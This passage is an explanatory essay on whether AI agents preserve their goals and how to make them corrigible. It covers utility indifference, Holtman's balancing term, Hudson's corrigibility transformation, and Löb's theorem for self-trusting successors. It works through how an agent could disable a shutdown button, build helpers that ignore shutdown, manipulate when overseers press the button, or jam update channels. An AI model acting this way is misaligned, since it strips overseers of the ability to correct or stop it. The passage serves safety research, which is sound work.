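The two sides are adding up different things. Let s_t be the state of the world at time t, V_now the agent's valuation of states at the time it chooses, and V_t the valuation it will have at time t. An agent could maximise either of these sums:

Σ V_now(s_t)

Σ V_t(s_t)

Suppose Marian now values a day of painting at 1 and a day at the beach at 0. By the V_now sum, pressing the button is worth 1 + 1 = 2 and leaving it alone is worth 1 + 0 = 1, so she should press. By the V_t sum, pressing is still worth 2, but leaving it alone is worth 1 plus the value her new valuation gives the beach day. She should press if that value is below 1, can do either if it is exactly 1, and should give up her goal if it is above 1. An agent that maximises the V_t sum is the hedonistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' theorems, and it will look for a goal that is easy to satisfy.

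Critics have accused Southan and colleagues of assuming such an agent. Southan and colleagues reply that Marian need not gain any satisfaction from dropping her goal, and claim only that dropping it leaves none of her goals unsatisfied. This is a constraint on choice and would work badly as a quantity to maximise. If Marian simply minimised the number of goals she would fail at while she still had them, a 10 per cent chance of running out of paint on Tuesday would make her abandon the wall.

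The argument also applies to agents that can see past their next step. A short-sighted paperclip agent might not care whether making 10 paperclips now also turned it into a cake lover, because it would get 10 paperclips at once either way. Marian, however, foresees Tuesday. Southan and colleagues hold that she can take Tuesday into account and still treat the unpainted wall as irrelevant, since she won't want it painted by then.

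Some human goals work like this. Someone who means to have a glass of water whenever they are thirsty has not failed if they are never thirsty. The philosopher Derek Parfit called desires of this kind conditional on their own persistence. But a parent who wants their child to be safe would be horrified by a drug that made them stop caring, because they want the child to be safe whether or not they will still care. Marian can leave the button alone if her goal is like the thirsty person's, but the delay objection succeeds if it is like the parent's.

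The paperclip agent's goal is like the parent's, since its utility function counts paperclips whether or not the agent will still want them. Southan and colleagues define a goal more broadly, as an end that the agent intends to bring about, so their argument doesn't affect the theorems about such agents. But they do show that predicting that every rational agent will preserve its goals assumes something about what kind of goals those agents have.

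There may be good grounds for that assumption. Many human goals have the parent's form, and an agent that dropped a long project whenever it expected to lose interest would be of little use to anyone. But these are claims about people and what designers are likely to build, so they give us less confidence about a mind very unlike either.

### Irrational over a period

The timing argument also assumes that if Marian is irrational, she is irrational at some particular moment. The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum rejects this assumption for goals that take time. He thinks someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it, as Andreou (2023) explains in a discussion of Tenenbaum's book. A writer with a year to finish a novel can take any particular afternoon off without really harming the book. If she takes every afternoon off, she will have no novel, but we can't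 say which afternoon was the mistake.

If Tenenbaum is right, we can't show that Marian is rational by checking Monday and Tuesday separately. But all year, the writer wants to finish her novel, while Marian wants a blue wall only until Tuesday morning. Someone who changes their mind about a career halfway through training also leaves work unfinished, and we don't usually call the whole period irrational. To call Marian irrational over the two days, we would have to say that Monday's goal is still the standard for judging what she does on Tuesday, which Southan and colleagues deny.

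*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) identifies another gap in instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same instrumental ones. The gap is that most discussions are about whether something would serve a single goal, when an agent may have several. Something that serves one of them need not serve the set as a whole. The paper makes this point about self-preservation, but it applies equally to keeping a particular goal.

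Suppose Marian values a blue wall at 3 and a finished thesis at 10. If she keeps wanting to paint the wall, she will certainly finish it, but her chance of finishing the thesis will be 0.5. If she loses that desire, she won't paint the wall, but her chance of finishing the thesis will be 0.9. Keeping the goal is worth 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 8, and losing it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so by her present values she should let herself lose it. She would still have reason to protect the overall weighting of goals that produced this answer. The example therefore counts against predicting that an agent will keep each of its goals, but not against the theorems about whole utility functions.

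Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, goes much further and suspects that nobody can define instrumental convergence clearly enough to make real predictions with it. That seems too strong for goal preservation, because Everitt and colleagues stated their assumptions exactly. The complaint is fairer for informal versions of the idea, which often don't distinguish what an agent will do from what it would be irrational not to do.

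### Whether reason can criticise a final goal

An agent might also give up a goal because it decided that the goal was not worth having. Whether reason alone could lead it to that conclusion depends on where reasons come from. Desire-based theories hold that an agent's reasons depend on what it wants, while value-based theories hold that they depend on what is worth wanting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows that pressing a certain button will do so. A value-based theorist can say that he has no reason to press it, even though doing so would satisfy his strongest desire.

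Even if the value-based theory is true, a paperclip agent wouldn't necessarily give up its goal. The agent could learn that paperclips have no independent value, but this wouldn't change how many paperclips it expects from each action, so it wouldn't change the agent's choices. The discovery would affect those choices only if the agent cared about having worthwhile goals, and an agent that values only paperclips doesn't.

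The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig thinks this picture separates goals from understanding too sharply. In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), he distinguishes the engineer's notion of autonomy, acting without human guidance, from the philosopher's, deciding for oneself what to live by. Most writers on advanced AI assume that a machine could never have the philosopher's kind, because changing its final goal would work against that goal. Totschnig replies that a general intelligence has to interpret its goal through its own understanding of the world, so as that understanding develops, it may come to see the goal differently and modify it.

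The computer scientist Louise Dennis answered him in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020). She agrees that a rational agent might choose an action that changes its goal, and that values matter in decision-making. But she doubts that an artificial intelligence would be a pure utility maximiser, and she doesn't accept that an agent must be able to change its goal to be fully autonomous. A person who has cared about one thing all their life may still be fully autonomous.

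Part of this disagreement is about the word "goal". In many agent programs, a goal is a state that the program is currently trying to reach, such as having a parcel delivered, and the program drops it when the parcel arrives or the address turns out not to exist. Nobody thinks this is irrational. Totschnig means something deeper by "goal", but he also expects an autonomous agent's values to guide any change of goal. If so, the values play the role of the utility function in the theorems, and we can ask, as we did about the goal, whether the agent would let someone replace them.

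The philosopher Steve Petersen describes how a final goal could change without relying on a deeper one. In *Superintelligence as Superethical* (2017), he argues that an agent with a complex and vague goal has to work out what the goal amounts to, which it does by making its various aims cohere. He sees no sharp line between specifying a vague goal and revising it.

The paperclip agent would face this problem if its makers had given it the goal in ordinary words. One precise version of the goal, U₁, counts only metal clips, and another, U₂, also counts plastic ones. The vague goal doesn't favour either. Suppose the agent settles on U₂ because plastic clips do everything it valued metal ones for. Judged by U₁, that was a loss, since the agent will now put effort into plastic. But the agent never had U₁. Its actual goal was less definite and didn't forbid the choice, yet the agent now ranks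 some actions that it couldn't rank before.

The theorems on goal preservation don't apply to this case because they start from an exact utility function. The same example also suggests a limit to how far the pursuit of coherence can change an agent's goals. It can lead an agent from valuing "paperclips" to valuing "paperclips, including plastic ones", and perhaps, over many steps, to a surprising goal. But if all the agent's aims concern paperclips, little in them would lead it to value human welfare. Petersen is more hopeful, but his argument is about agents that have had to learn complex goals, and such agents have far more material to make coherent.

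### Utility indifference

Even if Southan and colleagues' timing argument is right, it shows only that a rational agent *may* give up its goal. Designers who might need to correct an agent want one that will let them replace its goal. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it doesn't resist correction or shutdown. Raemon (2025), in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important [IABIED Resources]*, says that the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made a "pretty concerted attempt" to find out how to build a corrigible agent.

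*Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, studies an agent with a shutdown button. The agent has a normal utility function U_N, such as counting paperclips, and a shutdown function U_S that rewards it for switching itself off. If the agent simply swaps from U_N to U_S when someone presses the button, it has a reason to interfere with the button. Suppose it expects a utility of 1,000 if nobody presses the button and 10 if somebody does, and the chance of a press is one half. Leaving the button alone then has an expected utility of 505, while disabling it has an expected utility of 999 if doing so uses up one paperclip.

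Utility indifference, which Armstrong had proposed earlier, removes this reason by paying the agent for what it loses. In simplified form, the agent's utility after taking an action a is

U_N if nobody presses the button, and U_S + θ(a) if somebody does, where

θ(a) = E[U_N, given a and no press] − E[U_S, given a and a press].

In the example, θ is 1,000 − 10 = 990. The agent now expects 1,000 whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't give up even one paperclip to disable the button. It will also shut down after a press, because θ is already fixed by then and only U_S is left to maximise.

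This method has a weakness when the agent can build a helper. Suppose the total would be 1,999 paperclips with a helper that obeys the button and 2,000 with one that ignores it, because the second needs no extra wiring. After a press, the disobedient helper would keep working, and U_S would be 0. But θ would then be 2,000 − 0, which makes up for the whole loss. The agent expects 2,000 from the disobedient helper and 1,999 from the obedient one, so it gives up the shutdown button to gain one paperclip.

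Utility indifference is not reflectively stable. Whatever the chance of a press, the press and no-press cases average out to E[U_N, given a and no press]. The agent therefore plans as though nobody will ever press the button, so a working button is useless to it.

Soares and colleagues found another fault, which they called managing the news. Suppose steel is equally likely to be expensive, allowing 800 paperclips, or cheap, allowing 1,200. If people press the button at random, the agent expects 1,000 paperclips given no press. If it can get them to press whenever steel is expensive, it will expect 1,200 given no press, without having made any more paperclips. A designer can remove this incentive by defining θ in terms of what would happen if something blocked the press, instead of what the agent expects given no press. That change doesn't give the agent any reason to build obedient helpers.

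### Holtman's balancing term

Koen Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* extends the same idea from a single shutdown to any replacement of the agent's reward function, and asks whether the agent will preserve the arrangement. Holtman adds a safety layer to the agent's utility function. When people replace an old reward function with a new one, the layer gives the agent a single balancing payment. In simplified notation, with x as the state of the world at that moment, the payment is

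V_old(x) − V_new(x),

where each V is the total that the agent could expect from then on if it pursued that function. An agent that expects 1,000 from its old function and 600 from its new one receives 400. It then has 600 + 400 = 1,000 to look forward to, the same as before.

The added utility is calculated on the assumption that the agent will pursue the new function properly. Suppose the agent secretly edits itself to ignore replacements, and would then score only 100 on the new function. After a replacement it can expect 100 + 400 = 500 instead of 1,000, so it has a reason to keep itself correctable. Holtman proved that the layer works as intended in a large class of what he calls non-hostile universes, and found that agents with the layer have an incentive to protect the layer's key parts. In his simulations, an agent without the layer, unlike one with it, diverted effort from its work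 into lobbying people to leave its rewards alone.

The balancing term has to be accurate. If the agent receives 350 instead of 400, it loses 50 when it is replaced, so it will give up as much as 50 to prevent a replacement. If it receives 450, it will try to provoke one. A powerful agent's estimates of its own future under two different utility functions could easily be off by more than that. The formula also gives no protection against a separate helper already running when the replacement happens, because the helper's interference lowers V_new(x) and the balancing term makes up the difference, as in the example from Soares and colleagues. Holtman acknowledges that a hostile universe may contain forces strong enough to break the layer, and he leaves open how to make an agent fail gracefully after a successful attack.

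### The corrigibility transformation

Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) avoids having to estimate what the agent would earn under a new goal. Hudson gives the agent an extra option at each step, which is to prevent any update to its goal at no cost. Let Q(a, prevent) be the reward that the agent expects by its original goal if it takes action a and uses this option. The transformed goal then rewards the agent, in simplified form, as follows:

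- Q(a, prevent) if it takes action a and prevents updates
- Q(a, prevent) + δ if it takes action a and accepts updates, where δ is a small bonus

The agent maximises this reward one step at a time. Suppose running the factory normally would yield 1,000 paperclips if there were no updates, and spending the morning jamming the designers' update channel would yield 995. An ordinary paperclip agent might think five paperclips worth losing to avoid updates. The transformed agent gains nothing by jamming the channel, because Q already assumes that it can prevent updates without giving anything up. It therefore runs the factory and accepts updates, for a reward of 1,000 + δ.

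The theorem about realistic agents doesn't apply here, because the transformed agent cares only about its reward for the current step, and long-run outcomes count only through the prediction Q. The bonus also gives the agent a preference for accepting updates, which utility indifference did not. In two experiments using gridworlds, simple simulated environments made of squares, Hudson found that agents could learn the transformed goals and that these goals led to the intended behaviour.

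The transformation works only if the agent correctly predicts what would happen without updates. To learn this, the agent may need some experience of preventing updates, and the designers can't correct it when it does. If the designers never let it prevent updates, a capable agent may work out that trying to has no effect, and its predictions will no longer describe a future without updates. The designers also have to train the agent to have the transformed goal, because the proof doesn't cover an agent whose goal merely resembles it.

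The basic version has the same problem with helpers. When the agent calculates Q, it assumes that no updates will happen, so it rates a helper that would resist updates as highly as one that wouldn't. Hudson's recursive version extends the requirement to any agents that a corrigible agent creates, any agents those agents create, and so on. It also stops an agent from deliberately modifying its own goal. To apply it, the designers must be able to say what counts as creating an agent. Copying the program onto another machine clearly counts, but it is less clear whether writing a script that reorders wire every night does, or persuading a factory manager that paperclips matter more than anything else.

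## Why an agent that relies on proof has trouble trusting its successor

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that an agent knows what each edit would do to it. That is reasonable for the staples edit, since a staple maximiser will obviously make fewer paperclips. It is much less reasonable if the technician offers the paperclip agent a far better mind and leaves its goal unchanged. The new agent would still want paperclips, but if its reasoning had a flaw, it might melt down the factory because it believed this would lead to more of them. Before accepting, the old agent needs reason to think that the new one will pursue the goal well.

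Those grounds can't depend on predicting the new agent's exact choices, according to the Vingean principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its makers couldn't foresee its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations of a game, and this justified the more abstract belief that it was trying to win and reasoning effectively about how to.

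In formal models, the principle becomes a rule that an agent may refer to its successor's actions only in general terms. For example, the paperclip agent may prove that every action its successor takes will be safe, but it may not rely on knowing that the successor will order 40 tonnes of wire on Tuesday.

### An agent that acts only on proof

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents that use mathematical proof to decide whether to build a successor. They wanted such agents to tile, meaning that each agent approves of a successor much like itself, with the same goals, so that the pattern repeats.

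Yudkowsky favoured proof because small risks add up. If each rewrite has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of ruining the agent's goal, the chance that the goal survives 1,000 rewrites is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Proofs don't add a new risk each time, because if the axioms are true, everything that follows from them is too. He also expected early rewrites to happen inside a computer chip, which is much more predictable than the outside world.

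Consider a simplified version of the paperclip agent. An action is *safe* if the stock of paperclips never falls after the agent takes it. The agent reasons in a formal theory T, a set of axioms and rules of inference at least as strong as Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers. It takes an action only if it has found a proof in T that the action is safe. Otherwise it does nothing, and we can suppose that doing nothing is always safe. (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents need a proof that an action will either achieve the goal or change nothing, but the difficulty is the same.)

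The agent now considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. Building it is an action, so the agent first has to prove that this is safe. The natural argument is:

1. The successor will take an action only if it has found a proof in T that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, the action is safe.
3. So every action the successor takes will be safe.
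4. So building the successor is safe.

The agent can establish the first premise by reading the successor's program. To establish the second, it must prove within T that all of T's proofs are reliable. This is different from relying on individual proofs in T, which the agent already does whenever it acts.

### Löb's theorem

Let □φ mean "there is a proof of φ in T", and let T ⊢ φ mean that T does prove φ. In 1955, the logician Martin Löb published this theorem:

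If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

In words, T can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" only if it can also prove φ itself.

The proof uses three facts about T. If T proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable. T proves that if an implication and its premise are both provable, then so is its conclusion. And T proves that if a statement is provable, then the fact that it is provable is also provable.

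The proof also needs a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ". Gödel's methods allow us to construct such a sentence in any theory of this strength. The steps are:

1. T ⊢ L → (□L → φ), by the definition of L.
2. T ⊢ □(L → (□L → φ)), by the first fact.
3. T ⊢ □L → (□□L → □φ), by using the second fact twice.
4. T ⊢ □L → □□L, by the third fact.
5. T ⊢ □L → □φ, from steps 3 and 4.
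6. Now suppose that T ⊢ □φ → φ. With step 5, this gives T ⊢ □L → φ.
7. But "□L → φ" is equivalent to L, so T ⊢ L, and by the first fact T ⊢ □L.
8. T ⊢ φ, from steps 6 and 7.

For the paperclip agent, let φ be "melting down the whole stock is safe". The second premise of the agent's argument covers every action, so if T proved that premise, it would prove that melting down the stock is safe if T can prove it safe. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove φ. The same reasoning applies to any other action, so an agent whose theory included blanket trust in its own proofs could justify doing anything.

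Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case. If φ is "0 = 1", then "□φ → φ" means that T is consistent. A theory of this strength that proves its own consistency therefore proves that 0 = 1.

The agent can still use a proof it has found. If it proves in T that ordering 40 tonnes of wire is safe, it can order the wire. It could even approve a successor that would only place that order. The difficulty concerns proofs that the successor will find later, which, by the Vingean principle, the agent can't go through in advance.

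A designer might try to get around the theorem by calling an action *acceptable* if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable, and letting the agent take any action that it has proved acceptable. This looser rule lets the agent trust its successor's proofs, since provable acceptability implies acceptability by definition. But it also permits every action. If φ is "melting down the stock is acceptable", then T ⊢ □φ → φ, so T proves φ by Löb's theorem, and the same argument works for any other action.

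### Successors with weaker theories

An agent can prove that a weaker theory is reliable. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ with the added axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ adds the same axiom about T₁, and so on. Each axiom is about the theory below, so Löb's theorem does not rule it out. An agent that reasons in T₅ can prove that a successor using T₄ will be safe, and that successor can approve one that uses T₃. After five generations the agent reasons in T₀ and can't approve another successor this way.

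Starting with T₁₀₀₀ only makes the chain longer. Logicians can also define a theory T_ω that combines all the theories with finite indices, and an agent that uses it could trust a successor that uses any of them. But the agent would have to pick a particular theory, such as the one with index one billion, and the index would fall with each successor after that. Stronger theories than T_ω are indexed by larger infinite ordinals, but every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so the chain would still end.

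The successors also get worse at mathematics. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones after each cut, and the player always wins eventually, whatever order they cut in. T₀ can prove this for hydras of any particular height, but not for all heights. T₁ can prove it for all heights because it adds the assumption that all those separate proofs are correct. An agent that wanted to improve itself would therefore have to accept a successor that might think faster but could prove less.

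### Parametric polymorphism

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe a way for an agent to pass on its theory without weakening it, called parametric polymorphism. They add a symbol κ to T, which stands for a whole number of unspecified size. The new theory, T_κ, has an extra axiom for every statement φ:

If κ > 0, then □φ → φ(κ − 1).

Here □φ means that T_κ itself proves φ, and φ(κ − 1) is φ with κ − 1 in place of κ. This is close to the trust that Löb's theorem rules out, but it applies only if κ is above zero, and each use reduces κ by one.

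The agent's rule changes too. It now takes an action only if it has proved that the stock of paperclips won't fall for the next κ steps. To build a successor with the same rule and the same theory, it can argue by cases:

- If κ is 0, there are no steps to worry about.
- If κ is above 0, the successor will act only after proving in T_κ that its action is safe for κ steps. By the extra axiom, the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. Building the successor takes one step, during which the stock doesn't fall, so the stock is safe for 1 + (κ − 1) = κ steps.

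That is what the agent's own rule requires, so the agent can build the successor. The successor can use the same argument to build the next agent, and the theory never gets weaker.

T_κ is consistent because its axioms are true whatever number κ stands for. When κ is 0, the extra axiom is trivially true. Suppose all the axioms are true when κ is 7. Then everything T_κ proves is also true when κ is 7. When κ is 8, the extra axiom is that whatever T_κ proves is true with 7 in place of κ, so it is true as well. The same reasoning works for every step up from 0. An outsider can therefore take a proof that an action is "safe for κ steps" as showing that it is safe for any number of steps, and so forever.

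The agent can't interpret its proofs this way. Nothing in T_κ implies that κ is at least ten, so the agent can't conclude from "safe for κ steps" that the stock will survive the next ten. The original goal was that the stock never falls, but the new goal refers to a number that corresponds to nothing in the factory. It is also hard to say what believing the axioms about κ would mean for a rational agent.

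An agent of this kind never discovers anything about κ, because the axioms are compatible with every value. A reply in *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* points this out to readers who thought that the chain must actually be finite, because a late enough agent would discover that κ had run out. But the agent is then judging safety by a number it can never learn anything about.

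The same paper contains another chain that never runs out, but it has a different drawback. In a sequence of theories S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on, Sₙ endorses the proofs of Sₙ₊₁ provided that n is not the code number of a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard theory of sets. Each theory can check by calculation that its own number meets this condition, but none can prove that every number does, because that would prove that ZF is consistent. This gap stops S₀ from converting its own proofs into proofs in S₁, and so from endorsing itself and running into Löb's theorem. But S₀ can prove that it would run into the theorem if every number met the condition. It therefore proves that some number doesn't, which means that ZF is inconsistent, and almost no mathematician believes that. An agent that used S₀ could trust its successors only by accepting a mathematical claim that is probably false.

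### Satisficers, meliorisers and maximisers

All the agents discussed so far are satisficers, which makes proof easier because the agent only has to show that each action its successor might take will be good enough. A maximiser would have to show that no other available plan is better, including plans that only the successor is clever enough to think of.

A *melioriser*, which comes between the two, looks for something at least as good as a fallback policy. If running the factory as usual yields 1,000 paperclips a day, a melioriser will build a successor that it can prove will make at least 1,000. *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* reports that researchers managed to make satisficers provably tile first and meliorisers second, and calls finding the optimal strategy untenable. However, the guarantee is only as good as the fallback. If the fallback yields ten paperclips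 a day, the agent may settle for a successor that makes eleven.

Yudkowsky considered satisficing too weak and maximising impossible for an agent with limited computing power. He also thought Schmidhuber's criterion for accepting a rewrite was underspecified. Probability raises a further problem because new evidence can overturn a judgement that a plan is probably best, whereas a proof stays valid however much the agent learns. A better-informed successor may therefore rightly drop the plan its parent was counting on. The 2013 paper has only a very crude extension to expected utility, and it leaves open how a self-modifying agent that reasons with probabilities should decide. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem doesn't obstruct such agents.

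The results therefore apply more to agents that look for provably adequate actions than to the utility maximisers of decision theory. When Yudkowsky announced the paper, one reader doubted that it would matter for any real machine. The reader argued that there could be ten billion equally plausible models of a self-improving AI, and that one might as well study the Chinese economy as an example. Yudkowsky agreed that a realistic AI would work very differently. But he thought that someone who couldn't say how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power would be too confused about chess to program a player with limited computing power.

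The reader's objection is a good one against κ, which is specific to one design, but it is weaker against the obstacle itself. Löb's theorem applies to every theory that contains enough arithmetic, so any agent that uses such a theory and demands a proof of its successor's reliability will face the obstacle.

### Theories that prove their own consistency

Some critics have proposed using a weaker theory. Willard (2001), in *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles*, constructed consistent theories that can prove their own consistency. We can add to any theory an axiom stating that no contradiction follows from its axioms, including the new one. In most theories of interest, the new axiom itself leads to a contradiction, by an argument like Gödel's.

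Willard avoided this by limiting how fast numbers can grow. His theories use subtraction and division, which never give a result larger than the numbers they start from. In such a theory, we can confirm that 6 × 7 = 42 by checking that 42 divided by 6 is 7, but we can't prove that every pair of numbers has a product. We can still prove a version of every Peano arithmetic theorem of the form "all numbers have property P", where P can be checked case by case.

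In *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program* (2018), Willard lists three disadvantages of the version that keeps addition:

- It can't prove that multiplication always gives a result. An agent that used it couldn't prove in general that x shelves with y boxes each hold some number of boxes, although it could prove this for all x and y up to a limit chosen in advance.
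- It has to use a method of proof called semantic tableaux, which is much less efficient than ordinary methods because it doesn't let the agent freely combine results it has already proved. Willard found a way to allow this for some simple statements, but allowing it for more complex ones would bring the contradiction back.
- Its consistency is an axiom and not something it derives from more basic principles.

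The third disadvantage should worry an agent's designers least, since they can check from outside that the axiom is true. Willard has other theories that can prove their own consistency under ordinary methods of proof, but these can't even prove that every number has a next one.

The paperclip agent also needs more than consistency. Its argument requires that whatever T proves to be safe really is safe, and a consistent theory can still prove false statements. Willard proved a variant of Löb's theorem for his own theories. If one of them is consistent and proves its version of those theorems of Peano arithmetic, it can't also prove "if this is provable, then it is true" for every statement of the same form. The statement "at every time, the stock is at least as large as it was before" has that form, so switching to a self-verifying theory doesn't supply the missing premise.

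Willard's theory does supply a substitute, which he calls the tangibility reflection principle. If the theory proves that something holds for all numbers, the agent may conclude that it holds for all numbers up to any *tangible* one. In one version, a number is tangible if it is smaller than the square root of some other number. Every number is tangible in ordinary arithmetic. Willard's theory can't prove that, but it can prove that any particular number, such as a billion, is tangible. If the agent measures time in seconds and its successor proves that the stock will never fall, the agent could then infer that it won't fall for a billion seconds, or nearly 32 years.

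This approach seems better than parametric polymorphism for an agent that plans only up to a fixed date, because the agent can say how long the guarantee lasts. The drawbacks are long proofs and limited arithmetic. An agent that cares about the whole future still has no proof that its successor will always be safe.

### The limits of any automatic check

A designer might give up on proof and use some other program to decide which changes to accept, such as a set of tests or a second AI that reviews the first. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) call such a program a gate. It takes the current agent and a proposed replacement as input, and it must always finish and answer "accept" or "reject". They proved that no gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else.

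Suppose a program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1, and otherwise scores 0. The current agent outputs 0. A proposed replacement contains a description of itself and runs the gate, the test for accepting replacements, on its own proposal. If the gate accepts it, the replacement outputs 0, so the gate has wrongly accepted a program that is no better than the current agent. If the gate rejects it, the replacement outputs 1, so the gate has wrongly rejected an improvement.

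Moser and colleagues extend the result to a program that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals, even when the program can read the code that generates the list. Random choices don't help either. If a gate tossed coins and was wrong no more than a third of the time on any proposal, another program could try every possible sequence of tosses and give the more probable answer. That program would be a perfect gate, which is impossible. Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder to construct a proposal that defeats it, but such a proposal still exists.

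The proofs allow programs to run for any length of time. If the gate instead scores each replacement by what it does within a time limit, and is given a fixed number of proposals, it can test them all. The self-referential replacement then fails because it can't finish running the gate before its time is up. But the gate is now reliable only about the time-limited score, and Moser and colleagues show that this score can rise while the real one falls. Suppose an agent can fill all 20 of its paperclip orders, but none within the time limit. Each update makes the agent fast enough at one order for it to count, but unable to fill another. After ten updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 10, and the number of orders the agent can fill, given enough time, has fallen from 20 to 10.

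Löb's theorem sets a different limit from the computability result, which shows that no automatic gate, whether or not it uses proofs, can both reject every bad change and accept every good one. A gate can still avoid accepting bad changes by rejecting everything. A more useful gate could accept a replacement only if it came with a proof that it was better, as in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. Moser and colleagues show that such a gate would miss infinitely many improvements, and a cautious designer might accept that. Löb's theorem causes trouble even for this designer, because the agent can't justify replacing itself with a faster agent that has the same goal and the same standards of proof, which is among the most harmless changes it could make. Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the obstacle, since a version of Löb's theorem holds for agents with bounded resources, provided the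 bounds are large enough.

Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that progress in verification and large language models is a reason to reconsider self-modifying systems that require a proof for each modification. Such a system could avoid the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem if each proof only had to show that the next version has some specified property and leaves the proof checker unchanged. People outside the system could then see that every later version would have the property. But the system would be following a fixed rule about its code, and would not have shown that its successors' actions will serve its goal. It also could never replace the checker with a better one.

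## Self-trust for agents that reason with probabilities

A utility maximiser can build a successor without proving it safe, as long as it expects more utility from building the successor than from not building it. That removes Löb's obstacle, but the agent still needs grounds for trusting probabilities it hasn't yet calculated and choices it hasn't yet made.

### Why Löb's theorem fails for probabilities

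The proof of Löb's theorem relies on the fact that if a statement is provable, it is provable that it is provable. The probabilistic version of this fact has to be slightly weaker. An agent that gives L a probability of at least 0.991 can be almost certain that it gives L at least 0.99, but it can't be equally certain that it gives L at least 0.991.

This small loss stops the proof. Löb's sentence L would now be equivalent to "if my probability for L is at least 0.99, then φ". The argument shows that φ follows if the agent's probability for L is at least 0.991, or any other figure above 0.99. The proof needs the same result for a threshold of exactly 0.99, which the argument doesn't establish.

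A counterexample shows that no proof can extend Löb's theorem to probabilities. Suppose the agent knows that its probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1. It can prove that 0 = 1 is false, so it can also prove that its probability for "0 = 1" is less than 0.99. It can therefore prove the statement "if my probability for '0 = 1' is at least 0.99, then 0 = 1", because the first half is false. If Löb's theorem held for probabilities, the agent could then prove that 0 = 1, which it has already disproved. The same argument doesn't work for proofs in a theory of arithmetic, because the theory would have to prove its own consistency to show that "0 = 1" has no proof.

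Some results about programs that cooperate by proving things about each other depend on Löb's theorem. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* points out that these results don't carry over directly to agents that reason with probabilities.

### A probability function that describes itself

The counterexample assumes that an agent can have consistent probabilities for statements about its own probabilities. This isn't obviously true. Let G be the sentence "the agent's probability for G is below 0.3", and suppose the agent knows its own probabilities exactly. Then no probability it gives G is consistent. If it gives G a probability below 0.3, it knows that G is true and should give it 1. If it gives G 0.3 or more, it knows that G is false and should give it 0.

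In 2013, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved that a consistent assignment exists if the agent knows its probabilities only *almost* exactly. Their function P meets the following condition for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

An agent with this function gives G a probability of 0.3. It is certain that this probability lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and it would be just as certain about any narrower interval around 0.3. But it isn't certain which side of 0.3 the probability is on, and it thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the probability is slightly below 0.3. G is true only if the probability is below 0.3, so 0.3 is the right probability for G.

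MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the result as a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive formal language can't define truth for its own sentences. The proof of the result uses a fixed-point theorem, so it shows that the function exists without giving a way to calculate it. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post about the result, says that the Löbian obstacle is still unresolved, because resolving it would take a computable version of the theory and a demonstration that a self-modifying agent could use it.

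### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced a computable way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about the probabilities themselves. Standard probability theory can't do this for an agent with limited time to think, because it requires the agent to know every logical consequence of its beliefs. Suppose, for example, that the 87,653rd digit of π is 7. This follows from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does, so the agent would have to be at least as sure of the digit as of the sum.

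Garrabrant and colleagues treat the agent's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the agent's probability for the sentence on day n is the share's price that day. A theorem prover slowly releases proved statements. Traders buy and sell at the agent's prices, each using a strategy that a computer can calculate reasonably quickly. The agent is a *logical inductor* if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

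Many useful properties follow from this condition. A logical inductor's probability for each sentence must settle down, because if the sentence's price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could get rich by repeatedly buying at 40 and selling at 60. If a fast program generates a list of theorems, the inductor learns to give the later ones high probabilities long before anyone has proved them. Otherwise, a trader could buy them cheaply and profit once they were proved.

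A logical inductor also learns to expect that a search for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic will find nothing within any stated time limit, but it never becomes certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent. This limited trust is enough for an agent that only has to plan up to some date.

### The self-trust theorem

The probability a logical inductor gives a statement today is approximately equal to the probability it expects to give it later. This alone doesn't amount to trust in its later self. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter version of the paper, gives the example of an agent that expects to work out whether φ is true and then react insanely, giving φ a probability of 0 if it is true and 1 if it is false. If the agent now thinks φ is 50 per cent likely, its expected later probability is also 50 per cent, but it has good reason to distrust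 its later self.

The self-trust theorem rules this out:

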